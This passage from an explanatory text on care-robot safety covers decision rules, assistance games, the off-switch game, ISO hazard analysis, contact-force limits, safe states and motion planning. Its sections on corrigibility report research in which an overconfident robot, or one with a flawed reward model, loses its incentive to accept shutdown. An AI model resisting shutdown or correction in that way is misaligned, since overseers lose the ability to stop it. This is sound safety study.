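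The group has already agreed that the robot will not keep pressing her, so a constraint would remove that option, and expected utility would then favour asking. The calculation shows why the constraint is worth having. Pressing beats asking by only 0.5, and that depends on scoring a double dose at −10. At −20, the two options tie. The −10 looks doubtful because, if the nurse were unreachable, the same figures would have the robot press her rather than leave her alone whenever it was more than 62.5 per cent sure that she had forgotten. A nurse who would want to be 99 per cent sure before pressing is in effect scoring the double dose at −594, if the other scores stay the same. Even if the robot never acts on the utility function, it is useful for checking what a harmless-looking number implies.

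Eckersley proposed his margin rule for uncertainty about values, and it would not help with this uncertainty about facts. Pressing has a wide lead because it is the best option in 95 cases out of 100, and the rule does not depend on how bad the other five are.

Worst-case reasoning can also go wrong. Suppose the nurse is across town and the woman hates being reported, so that asking carries a penalty of 3 instead of 1 and yields (−3, +1). The worst outcome of asking is now −3, compared with −2 for leaving her alone. Under maximin the robot leaves her alone, even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that she has forgotten, and it would do the same on the following evenings. The table leaves out the resulting harm because it covers only one evening, and a week without tablets is much worse than −2.

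Maximin's choice also depends on where the designer sets zero. Suppose she scores every option relative to leaving the woman alone, which is a natural choice. With the original figures, asking becomes (−1, +5) and leaving becomes (0, 0), so maximin now favours leaving her, though the facts are the same. Expected utility and minimax regret would rank the options as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same weakness in their cautious planner. Unless another action is better under every candidate function, the planner always picks whichever action the designer scored as zero.

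Minimax regret works better for the expensive nurse. The largest regret is 3 for asking and 6 for leaving her, so the robot asks. But this rule is odd too, because removing an option the robot would not choose can change how it ranks the others. If a constraint removes pressing, the best available outcome on a forgotten evening falls from +4 to +1, and the largest regret of leaving her falls from 6 to 3, which ties with asking.

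None of the three rules should control the robot alone. The designer can be fairly comfortable when they agree, but when they disagree, as they do over the expensive nurse, the people involved should settle the case beforehand. Expected utility at least accounts for how likely each explanation is, which matters for something that happens every evening.

### When the robot should ask

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a robot that helps someone whose goals it does not fully know. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and learns from what the human does. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding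 the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and write that this work probably explains why some researchers see alignment as matching objective functions.

Early assistance games had about ten possible reward settings or fewer, and goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings. That is a large advance in computing, but it does not show that a robot can interpret a frightened person's behavior.

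*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot will defer to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. If the human always judges correctly, they will stop the plan only if it would do harm, so announcing it is never worse than the other choices. Announcing it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

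The result changes if the human makes mistakes. In the tablet example, suppose asking has no drawbacks, but the person who answers is sometimes wrong, and equally often whether or not the woman forgot. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that she forgot, asking beats pressing only if that person is right more than about 92 per cent of the time. If the robot is 70 per cent sure, 58 per cent is enough. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable an adviser must be for the robot to listen. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

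Designers therefore can't get a deferential robot just by making it more uncertain. In the off-switch game, an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that is too uncertain is not much use. The loss from excessive uncertainty grows with the number of actions available to the robot. If a care robot phoned the nurse about every cup of tea, the nurse would soon stop answering. Too little uncertainty is more dangerous, though. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

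This deference does not fit well with the woman's right to refuse. In an assistance game, the robot defers because her decision is good evidence about what is best for her. As her dementia progresses, her decisions become weaker evidence, and the robot has less reason to defer. But her nurse and the ACCOMPANY focus groups gave weight to an older person's refusal because the choice was that person's own, and not only because it was likely to be right. If the group wants her refusal to count for that reason, the designer should write it as a constraint.

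### When the robot's model of her is wrong

Whether the robot asks also depends on how it interprets her words. The 95 per cent figure leaves out her statement that she had already had the tablet. Suppose she says this on 90 per cent of the evenings when it is true and on 30 per cent of the evenings when she forgot. The probability that she forgot then falls to 87 per cent, and the robot asks the nurse. If the designer assumes that a person with dementia is equally likely to say it either way, the probability stays at 95 per cent and the robot presses. The two results differ only because of an assumption about her, which a designer who has never met her could easily get wrong.

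The usual model assumes that people choose well on the whole but make random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Mistakes caused by confusion aren't random. A woman who thinks every evening that it is still morning will refuse her evening tablet every time, and a robot using this model will conclude that she dislikes it. Assistance games also assume that the human can work out what the robot believes and may act with that in mind, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes, but few people of any age do this with a machine.

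A robot may also lack the right concept altogether. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from her orders and then did what they estimated she would want. With a correct model, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys, because people sometimes give poor orders. Robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person obeyed too little and could do worse than the always-obedient robot, while those whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than it. A designer who is unsure whether stomach upset, dinner or visitors matter should therefore include them in the model.

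Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any preferences it can represent would explain it. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped the robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse. For the tablet, obeying means accepting the refusal, so the robot would still need to tell the nurse about several missed doses in a row.

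A robot that serves several people also has to consider that they might mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that theorems from voting theory apply when those people want different things, and that they may misrepresent their preferences. For example, a daughter who wants a message after every refusal has a reason to exaggerate how much she worries.

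*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which mistakes in the robot's reward model remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey thinks it is important to consider systems that would still obey even if only one small, verified part of the software worked correctly. For the woman, that means a stop button that works whatever the robot believes about her tablet, her dinner or her state of mind.

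## Setting physical limits for the worst credible case

A robot that misunderstands the woman can still be safe beside her if its arm cannot hurt her. Designers therefore set limits on force, speed and pressure that hold whatever the software decides. They find these limits by *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the ways a machine could harm someone. ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the general standard for it. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers apply it to robots that work close to people.

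### From a list of hazards to a set of measures

1. Describe the robot, the task, the room and the person. For the cardigan, this includes her stiff shoulder, her fragile skin and whether she sits or stands.
2. List what could harm her in ordinary use, in foreseeable misuse and after any single fault. *Foreseeable misuse* is use that the maker did not intend but can expect, such as leaning on the arm like a handrail. A *single fault* is one part failing while everything else works.
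3. Rate how severe each harm would be for her, and how likely it is.
4. Remove the hazard by changing the design, if possible.
5. Guard against what remains, for example with a sensor that stops the arm.
6. Warn people about whatever is left.
7. Check by measurement that each measure works, look for new hazards that it has created, and go round again.

The order of steps 4 to 6 matters because each depends on more things going right than the one before. A motor too weak to tear skin protects a woman with dementia even if every sensor fails. A guard works only if its sensor does, and a warning works only if someone remembers it, which rules out most warnings addressed to her. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the next safety standard for care robots, follows the same order for most hazards.

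In the draft, a safety function must be more dependable when the harm is more severe, more probable or harder for the person to avoid. A factory worker who sees a robot arm coming can usually step back, but the woman may not be able to, so a sensor that is good enough for the factory may not be good enough for her.

For the cardigan, part of an invented analysis might look like this:

| What could happen | Design | Guard | Warn |
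|---|---|---|---|
| The cuff catches on her thumb and the arm keeps pulling | A magnetic joint in the gripper that parts at a set force | Stop when the pull rises | Ask the nurse to check for rings and loose dressings |
| The force sensor fails and reads zero | The same magnetic joint, which needs no sensor | Test the sensor before each dressing | Tell the nurse when a test fails |
| She leans on the arm | Dress her sitting down | Detect a downward load and hold still | Ask her daughter not to use it as a handrail |
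| The power fails with the sleeve half on | A gripper that opens without power | A reserve battery | Alert the nurse |

A safeguard against one hazard can make another worse. The magnetic joint protects her thumb, but it would give way if she leaned on the gripper, which increases the third hazard. Dressing her in a chair with armrests removes most of that hazard, although she could still stand up halfway through.

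### Credible and merely imaginable cases

Under maximin, a designer compares options only by their worst outcomes, so the list of cases needs a limit. If the designer considered every imaginable case, the robot would never move, because any movement could conceivably end in an injury. But a robot that never moves also has a worst case, since the woman may fall while dressing alone.

A case counts as credible if something like it has happened before, if a known part can fail in that way, or if people with the user's condition are known to behave like that. Examples include night-time confusion, a flat battery and a daughter in a hurry. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which is for robots that have to balance, similarly covers intended use and any misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

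Designers often dismiss two simultaneous faults as too unlikely to matter, sometimes wrongly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 robots each help with two dressings a day, a cuff catches in one dressing out of 50, and each robot's force sensor fails once in ten years, which makes about 50 sensor failures a year. If every robot tests its sensor just before each dressing, a failure matters only if it happens in the five minutes or so that follow. Across all 500 robots, such a failure would coincide with a caught cuff about once in 140 years. If nobody tests the sensors, a robot with a failed sensor keeps working until the next caught cuff, on average 25 days later. Almost all of the 50 failures would then end with the arm pulling on a trapped thumb.

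Whether a coincidence is credible depends partly on the design, particularly on how long a fault can stay hidden. What counts as credible also changes over time. The 2024 draft has new clauses on cybersecurity, so a stranger taking control of the arm is no longer considered too far-fetched for a safety standard.

When designers leave a case out, they should write down why. "We assume that she is seated" is a reason a nurse can check and correct. If the robot is on open sale, the worst credible user is frailer than the woman in the example, so the designer has to decide who the robot is for before setting any limits.

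### What ISO 13482 covers

Most robots that help people at home fall under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition sets safety requirements for personal care robots. ISO is replacing that edition, but the new one was still not out in mid-2026. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. Late that month, DIN, the German standards body, also still listed the revision as unfinished in *Robotics*. Until ISO publishes the revision, designers have to work to the 2014 edition.

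The draft that ISO sent out for comment in 2024 covers service robots in general, at home and in business, though the final text may differ. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people, gives wearable robots their own chapter, and adds requirements on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. It also contains requirements on physical contact, autonomous decisions and mental stress.

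The draft excludes industrial robots, toys, flying and water-borne robots, military robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. Two other exclusions matter more in elder care:

- *Robots that are medical devices.* This depends on what the maker says the robot is for. Bessler and colleagues quote a definition of a rehabilitation robot as a medical robot "intended by its manufacturer" for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation. An arm sold as a household helper could therefore come under ISO 13482, while the same arm sold to compensate for a paralysed shoulder would come under medical rules and a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-78. Bessler and colleagues think that makers of medical robots can still borrow methods from ISO 13482 if they allow for the differences.
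- *Transporting people.* The draft sets no requirements for it, so a robot that lifts a resident out of bed and drives her to a chair may fall partly into a gap.

The draft also relies on other standards, two of which contain data on how fast people approach a machine and on the dimensions of the human body. It warns that designers who use these data must consider whether they suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". Contact limits also need to be checked for whether they suit the intended users.

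### Whose pain the contact limits measure

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a document about robots that share a workspace with people. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, absorbed that document's requirements. ISO 10218 remains a standard for workplaces, so a care robot's designer can borrow the limits but can't claim they were set for homes.

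ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for 29 places on the body. Accidental contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even slight injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* traces part of the limits to a study of 100 people. Later experiments have also used healthy adults, and often only men. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body.

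The limits may be too high even for healthy men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports on 40 men for whom contact began to hurt at forces below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. Men who continued to the most pain they could bear exceeded those limits, and very few of them had even minor bruises. The researchers, like others in the field, used the third quartile as their representative value. Three quarters of the measured thresholds are at or below this value, so a robot that reached it would already have hurt most of the volunteers.

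A limit for each part of the body may not be enough either. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found that sharper surfaces hurt at lower forces. A designer can therefore learn little about the edge of a cuff from a limit measured with a rounded pad.

Pain is a reasonable basis for limits in healthy adults because, as Park and colleagues assume, it begins before even a mild injury. It is a doubtful basis for the woman. Bessler and colleagues point out that illness can change how people perceive pain, and long-standing diabetes can dull feeling in the hands. Dementia may also prevent her from saying that something hurts. A robot that dresses someone touches her on purpose, for minutes at a time, but the existing limits, as Bessler and colleagues also note, come from healthy adults and cover only accidental contact.

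Older skin can also tear, an injury these experiments did not test for. A *skin tear* is a wound in which mechanical force separates layers of skin, sometimes peeling back a flap. *Pilot parallel randomised controlled trial of protective socks against usual care* describes rubbing and glancing blows to an arm or leg as frequent causes. *Knowledge status of skin tear prevention*, a survey of nurses, adds careless use of equipment and reports that about 80 per cent of tears occur on the limbs. A robot dragging a sleeve along a forearm combines several of these causes because the cloth pulls along the skin, whereas the pain experiments measured how hard something could press into it.

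Skin tears are common enough in care homes to count as a credible harm. *Development and Validation of the Content of a Mobile Digital Board-Game Application* summarises a study of 380 residents in Ontario, in which 20.8 per cent had a skin tear at the first check and the incidence over the next four weeks was 18.9 per cent. The risk was somewhat higher for residents who needed help with daily activities such as dressing, who are also the people who would be offered a dressing robot.

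A nurse can tell more about the woman's risk from her skin and her history of tears than from her age. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier studies in *Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults* and found that people with purpura, purple patches caused by bleeding under the skin, had about 3.3 times the odds of a tear. People who had already had a tear had 9.3 times the odds, or 3.8 times when one very different set of results was left out. Age made no statistically significant difference in the two studies they could pool. The review gives its number of participants as 6,206 in one place and 17,983 in another, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the general pattern.

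There is no published safe force for this woman's forearm. Bessler and colleagues call for acceptable limits for forces on both skin and joints, and for reliable ways of measuring them. In the meantime, a cautious designer can keep the robot well below the industrial limits and measure the force a skilled carer uses. If a nurse who has dressed the woman for years pulls the sleeve with a small force gauge in her hand, the highest reading over a few weeks is a sensible starting limit for the robot.

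### The cardigan sleeve in numbers

Suppose the nurse never pulls harder than 15 newtons (N), about the weight of a litre and a half of water. The figures in this example are invented. The designer needs to know how fast the arm can move without pulling harder than 15 N when the cuff catches.

The first thing to work out is the energy of the moving arm, ½*mv*², where *m* is its effective mass, meaning the mass that a person feels when the arm bumps into her, and *v* is its speed. An effective mass of 3 kg gives:

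- at 0.25 m/s: ½ × 3 × 0.25² ≈ 0.09 joules
- at 1 m/s: ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 joules

Four times the speed means sixteen times the energy, so slowing down is a cheap way of making a collision gentler.

A caught sleeve is worse than a collision in one respect, because the motor keeps pulling until the robot notices. Suppose the robot takes *t* = 0.1 seconds to notice and then switches the motor off, and the cloth stretches like a spring with a stiffness *k* of 1,000 N per metre. By then the cloth has stretched by *vt*, and the arm's remaining energy stretches it further. If *x* is the total stretch:

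½*kx*² = ½*k*(*vt*)² + ½*mv*²

The peak force, *kx*, equals *v* × √(*k*²*t*² + *mk*), or about 114 × *v* with these figures. At 0.25 m/s, the peak force on the woman's thumb is about 29 N, nearly twice the limit, and at 1 m/s it is 114 N. The arm must move no faster than 0.13 m/s to keep the force below 15 N.

The formula also shows that money is better spent on faster detection than on a lighter arm. Halving the arm's mass would raise the permitted speed only from 0.13 to 0.14 m/s, while halving the time the robot takes to detect the catch would raise it to 0.20 m/s. An engineer who looked only at the energy figures would probably choose the lighter arm.

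*Pressure* is force divided by the area it acts on. A force of 100 N spread over 10 cm² of forearm produces a pressure of 10 N per cm². The same force on the 1 cm² where a seam crosses her thumb produces 100 N per cm². Soft, wide cuffs therefore reduce the pressure on her skin even when the force stays the same.

Padding does not protect the person's shoulder from being twisted. If the robot pulls sideways with 100 N at a point 50 cm from the joint, the turning effect on the shoulder is about the same as that of a 10 kg weight hanging from that point of an outstretched arm. The designer therefore needs a separate limit for the joint. A physiotherapist could measure how far the shoulder moves comfortably, and the robot could keep its movements some way inside that range. The 2024 draft puts its requirements on assistance that takes a joint beyond its range of motion in the chapter on wearable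 robots, but a robot arm that pulls on a sleeve can do the same damage.

### When stopping is the wrong response

A *safe state* is the condition a robot enters after a fault, chosen so that the person is not harmed. Standing still with the power off is usually a safe state for a welding arm behind a fence, but even in industry this is not always enough. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) wants automation teams to define approved exit states for robots that lose their permission to act.

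Suppose a robot is steadying the woman as she gets out of bed. Her hips are 40 cm above the mattress and the arm is carrying 30 kg of her weight when a motor controller fails. If the robot cuts the power and the arm goes limp, she drops. The fall releases about 30 × 9.8 × 0.4 = 118 joules, nearly 80 times the energy of the arm moving at 1 m/s. If the arm locks, she hangs in a half-standing position that she cannot hold for long. The best response is to lower her slowly back on to the bed. At 10 cm per second this takes four seconds, so the designer has to guarantee four seconds of controlled movement after the fault. This requires reserve power, a brake that releases gradually and a second controller independent of the first.

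The right safe state depends on what the robot is doing:

| Task | If the power simply goes off | Better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying part of her weight | She drops | Lower her, then let go |
| Pulling a sleeve | A locked gripper ties her to the robot | Stop pulling, release the cloth, stay still |
| Handing her hot tea | The arm sags and spills it | Hold the cup upright and wait |
| Driving through the bathroom door | The robot blocks her way | Stop and free the wheels, so that someone can push it |

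A stop button has to trigger these responses as well. If the woman presses it while the robot is holding her up, the robot should put her down gently, because cutting the power at that moment would be dangerous. For the button to work even when the software has crashed, engineers will have to build the lowering mechanism into the hardware.

Some situations call for two incompatible safe states. If a sleeve cuff has caught on a woman's thumb while she is leaning on the robot's gripper, letting go frees her thumb but removes her support. The robot can't reliably choose between holding on and letting go, because it would first have to work out how much she is leaning and how badly she is caught. Dressing her in a chair is a better solution.

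### Robots that can fall

A wheeled robot with a broad base stays upright when its battery dies. A walking robot needs power to keep its balance, which makes a safe state harder to find. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, gives this difference as the reason for a separate standard.

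Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds, or 90 kg, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor can release about 700 joules in a fall, roughly 470 times the arm's energy at 1 m/s. Michele Silva, a safety engineer, told the newspaper that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you".

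Neura Robotics, a German company, says that when its 80 kg humanoid starts to fall, it first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses on to itself like a building in a controlled demolition. That should help a person standing a metre away, but not someone holding the robot's arm, and people will often be holding on to care robots.

Other makers leave out the legs. Yuzhe Qin, a co-founder of Dexmate, told the newspaper that his company's wheeled robot carries its battery in the base and "will not fall". That may be true in a warehouse, but a light robot in a flat can tip if somebody pulls on it. Suppose a robot weighs 25 kg and has a base 34 cm wide, so that its edge is 17 cm from the centre. If the woman grabs its mast 1.1 m above the floor, a sideways pull of 25 × 9.8 × 0.17 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 38 N is enough to tip it. That is about the weight of four bags of sugar and far less than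 most people put on a handrail when they stumble. The designer can add weight low down or widen the base, but either change makes the robot harder to move through an old flat.

No published safety standard deals specifically with humanoids. An ISO working group of more than 120 experts from 17 countries began writing one in May 2025 and aims to publish it around May 2028. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, which the committee itself reviews. The standard will apply only to industrial sites that keep the public out, and a second part will cover installing the robots there. For other places, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of that standard covers robots that tip over while travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something, but it is meant for a wide range of machines.

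China's industry ministry wants at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports a published international standard for testing how well legged service robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that does well in these tests probably falls less often, but the tests set no limits on harm to a person it falls on. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lagged behind the technology.

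### Injuries on record

Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by their robots. This is weak evidence of safety, because the makers have an interest in reporting none and few humanoids yet work near the public. It also doesn't cover injuries or recalls involving other care robots.

The incidents that reached the press were in entertainment. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a child, who was not seriously hurt. At a restaurant in California, a robot moved uncontrollably, struck a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners, according to Kikar HaShabbat's Hebrew retelling of the newspaper's report. Neither robot was caring for anyone, but both incidents show that the list of credible cases should include a crowd, a child or a dinner table within reach of a moving arm.

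Rehabilitation robots offer more relevant evidence, since patients are strapped to them. Bessler and colleagues used reports of adverse events with these machines to identify two main hazards, excessive force on soft tissues and excessive force on muscles and joints. For the woman, these are risks to her skin and her shoulder.

A team about to put robots in homes can start its own record of incidents. It should include near misses, such as a sleeve that left a red mark or a person using the robot to pull herself up, because serious injuries will be too rare in a small trial for the team to learn much from them.

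### The cost of caution

A robot that is too weak or too slow to help is unsafe for someone who depends on it. If it can't finish pulling a sleeve onto a woman's arm, she may stand up, turn round and try to do it herself, with one arm trapped and nobody there to steady her.

The designer can estimate this cost for each possible limit. Suppose the robot is clumsier than the nurse and sometimes has to pull harder to get the cloth over the elbow. The figures are again invented, and assume two dressings a day:

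| Force limit | Dressings that the robot abandons | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 40 in 100 | Nearly six times a week |
| 15 N | 10 in 100 | About three times a fortnight |
| 25 N | 1 in 100 | Once in seven weeks |

With a 10 N limit, the nurse would get so many calls that she would probably ask for a higher limit or stop using the robot. With a 25 N limit, the robot would be convenient but could pull much harder than the nurse ever does. It may be best to keep the limit at 15 N and buy a cardigan with wider sleeves, so that the robot abandons dressing less often without using more force.

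Moving very slowly may hurt her more than moving slightly faster. Drawing a 60 cm sleeve up her arm takes under five seconds at 0.13 m/s but half a minute at 0.02 m/s, and she has to keep a stiff shoulder raised the whole time.

Bessler and colleagues describe the same difficulty with rehabilitation robots. The part that touches the patient has to be soft enough not to injure her, yet stiff enough to pass on the forces that make the robot useful. The conflict is sharper for a lifting robot because it has to be able to hold up an adult. Its designer cannot remove the hazard by using a weak motor, and must rely on guards.

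Makers may be too cautious because an injury caused by a robot will be traced to it, while a fall it could have prevented looks like an ordinary accident. To correct for this, the designer can write the expected drawbacks beside each limit, so that the nurse and the woman see both. For the cardigan, the entry might read "15 N and 0.13 m/s; about three abandoned dressings a fortnight; she must be sitting down". All of these numbers depend on her keeping her arm roughly in the position the robot predicts.

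## Keeping within the limits when the person moves

The limit of 0.13 m/s for the cardigan assumed that only the robot was moving. Suppose the cuff has caught on the woman's thumb and she pulls her arm back at 0.3 m/s. The cloth then stretches at 0.43 m/s, and in the 0.1 seconds the robot needs to notice, the pull reaches 43 N, nearly three times the force limit. These figures are still invented, but Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* that people can move about ten times as fast as robots.

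### Everywhere her arm could be

The most cautious method is to keep the robot out of every place that any part of her body could reach before the robot could stop. Engineers call this region a *forward reachable set*. It depends on how fast she can move, not on what she is likely to do.

Suppose the robot's arm approaches the person at 0.25 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s². Her hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s.

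1. Braking takes 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.25 seconds, so the robot needs 0.45 seconds in all to stop.
2. In that time her hand can travel 1.6 × 0.45 = 0.72 m.
3. The robot travels 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 m while reacting and 0.25² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.03 m while braking.

The *separation distance* is the total, about 0.8 m. If *v* is the robot's speed, *w* hers, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking, the distance is:

S = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a)

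A robot that always keeps at least this far away will have stopped before she can touch it. The proof is just this arithmetic, but it holds only if she never moves faster than 1.6 m/s and the sensors correctly show where she is.

Nine tenths of the distance comes from her movement, so improving the robot helps only by shortening the time she has to move in:

| Change | Separation distance |
|---|---|
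| None | 0.80 m |
| Robot moves at 0.13 m/s | 0.56 m |
| Robot reacts in 0.1 seconds | 0.62 m |
| Robot brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.59 m |
| All three | 0.28 m |

These distances are practical for a robot that is crossing the room or waiting with the cardigan. They don't work for putting it on her, because dressing requires contact, and a robot that kept to the rule would never begin. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. If the software assumes that the person could be anywhere, it finds no safe way for the robot to move.

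### Leaving out unlikely movements

A designer can shrink the reachable set by ignoring movements the person is very unlikely to make. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) does this for a wheeled robot that shares a room with someone walking. The software assigns odds to two places the person might be heading and updates them as she walks. If she walks straight between the two, a robot that relies on those odds may plan a path that runs into her. Planning around the full reachable set would prevent this, but the set takes up so much of the room that the robot makes little progress.

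Their method sets a probability threshold. The software treats every movement above it as equally likely, drops the rest, and computes the reachable set from the movements that remain.

Suppose the software estimates, for the next half second of dressing, a 60 per cent chance that the woman keeps her arm still, 25 per cent that she lowers it, 12 per cent that she bends her elbow and 3 per cent that she snatches it back. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the robot allows for the first three. The method tolerates some errors in these estimates. If the true chance of her lowering her arm were 50 per cent, the robot would behave the same way, because it already allows for that movement.

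This method can fail if an error puts a movement on the wrong side of the threshold. On a confused evening the true chance of a snatch might be 20 per cent, and the robot would still ignore it. Even if the 3 per cent is correct and each half second is independent, the chance of at least one snatch during a five-second dressing is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. The threshold also takes no account of harm, so the robot treats a snatch that could tear her skin like a harmless wriggle. The designer should therefore set the threshold for the whole dressing, not for each half second, and keep dangerous movements on the list however rare they are.

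The software can also detect when its predictions are poor. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a small drone fly around a person while its software tracked how well a model predicted that person's movements. When the model did badly, its predictions quickly became more uncertain, so the drone had to allow for more possible movements. This is a problem for dressing because the software adjusts only after the person has moved unexpectedly. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues warn in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that a person can always move in a way the model considered too unlikely, so a robot's plan may only appear safe.

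Bansal and colleagues show how to calculate how long the software takes to correct a wrong estimate of what a person is doing. In a simple version, the software starts with a 95 per cent probability that the woman is holding her arm out for the sleeve and a 5 per cent probability that she is trying to get out of it. It observes her hand ten times a second, and each observation is three times as likely if she is trying to get out. The probability that she is trying to get out rises above half after three observations and reaches 97 per cent after six, which take 0.6 seconds. If she is withdrawing her arm at 0.1 m/s, it has moved 6 cm in that time, and the robot can follow. At 1.6 m/s it could have moved 96 cm, which is further than her arm can go.

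### From no contact to gentle contact

Li and colleagues change what the robot has to guarantee. In their definition, a person is safe if the robot avoids a collision or, when they do collide, the impact is gentle enough. They measure the impact like this:

Ω = (1 + e) × |v_R − v_H| ÷ (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and her hand, m_R and m_H are their masses, and *e* is how much they bounce apart. The robot must keep Ω below a maximum that the designer chooses. If the gripper has an effective mass of 3 kg, her hand and forearm 1.5 kg, and there is no bounce, the reduced mass is 1 kg, so Ω is numerically equal to the difference in velocity. The robot can therefore reduce the impact by moving along with her hand.

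Their planner repeats four steps while the robot works:

1. It uses recordings of the person's movements to predict, several steps ahead, a region that very probably contains her hand and a range for its velocity.
2. It looks for a path on which, at every step, the gripper is either outside that region or slow enough, relative to every velocity in the range, for a gentle impact.
3. It accepts only paths that end with the robot at a standstill.
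4. If it finds no new path at the next step, the robot follows the previous one to its end and stays there.

Li and colleagues prove that a robot controlled in this way keeps the person safe for the whole time it runs with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. Many other methods give a guarantee only for each time step separately, which is much weaker. With ten steps a second and a 99.9 per cent guarantee for each, the chance of something going wrong during a five-second dressing could be nearly 5 per cent.

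In a test with one person, a robot used the planner to help her into a sleeveless jacket. The gripper had to stay within 8 cm of her arm to fit the armhole. The planner that allowed gentle contact finished in 29 seconds. A version that had to avoid all contact took 224 seconds, because it needed much more data about her movements before it could find a way past her arm. In separate simulations with 15 kinds of human behaviour, neither version caused an unsafe collision.

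This large gain comes from changing the definition of safety, without a better robot. The jacket trial was an easy case, though, because the subject's fist was already through the armhole and the planner assumed that her shoulder was fixed and her elbow straight. The theorem also does not strictly cover the trial, because its confidence margins were so cautious that Li and colleagues replaced them with a fixed value to let the robot finish.

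The proof also depends on three assumptions, and the woman with the cardigan could break each of them:

- *Her hand's next position depends only on where her hand and the gripper are now.* She may keep her arm out on Monday and, from the same position on Tuesday, reach for the phone.
- *Her movements are smooth, even during a collision.* Li and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption, but think that it holds in practice for a slow robot whose arm gives way when pushed. A tremor or a fright is not smooth.
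- *Once the robot has stopped, she cannot hurt herself on it.* By their own formula, a hand that hits a motionless gripper at 1.6 m/s produces an Ω of 1.6, above the limit of 1 in the jacket trial. The proof allows other ways of stopping, such as releasing the sleeve, but only if she really is safe afterwards.

The first assumption has another weakness. The model predicts her hand's movement from positions alone, so its prediction is the same whether the gripper approaches her elbow slowly or quickly. *Expectable Motion Unit* is based on the observation that people who are startled or surprised by a robot may make a rapid involuntary movement, even if the robot's behaviour is physically harmless. Its method keeps the probability of such a movement below a set level. This is sensible for a robot that dresses a woman with dementia, because the movements that are hardest to predict are often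 caused by the robot.

Li and colleagues describe Ω as a force, but their formula gives an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. An impulse of 1 N·s is an average force of 20 N when spread over 0.05 seconds, but 100 N over 0.01 seconds. A designer with a limit in newtons for fragile skin has to find out how soft the contact is before turning that limit into a maximum for Ω, because softer contact spreads the impulse over more time.

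### A filter between the plan and the motors

Li and colleagues build safety into the planner. A *safety filter* is instead a separate layer that can be added to any planner. It checks each intended movement and replaces any that would break a limit with the nearest one that would not.

The most common mathematics for this uses *control barrier functions*. The designer defines a safety measure *h*, which is positive when there is some margin left, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter then allows only movements that satisfy

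dh/dt ≥ −α × h

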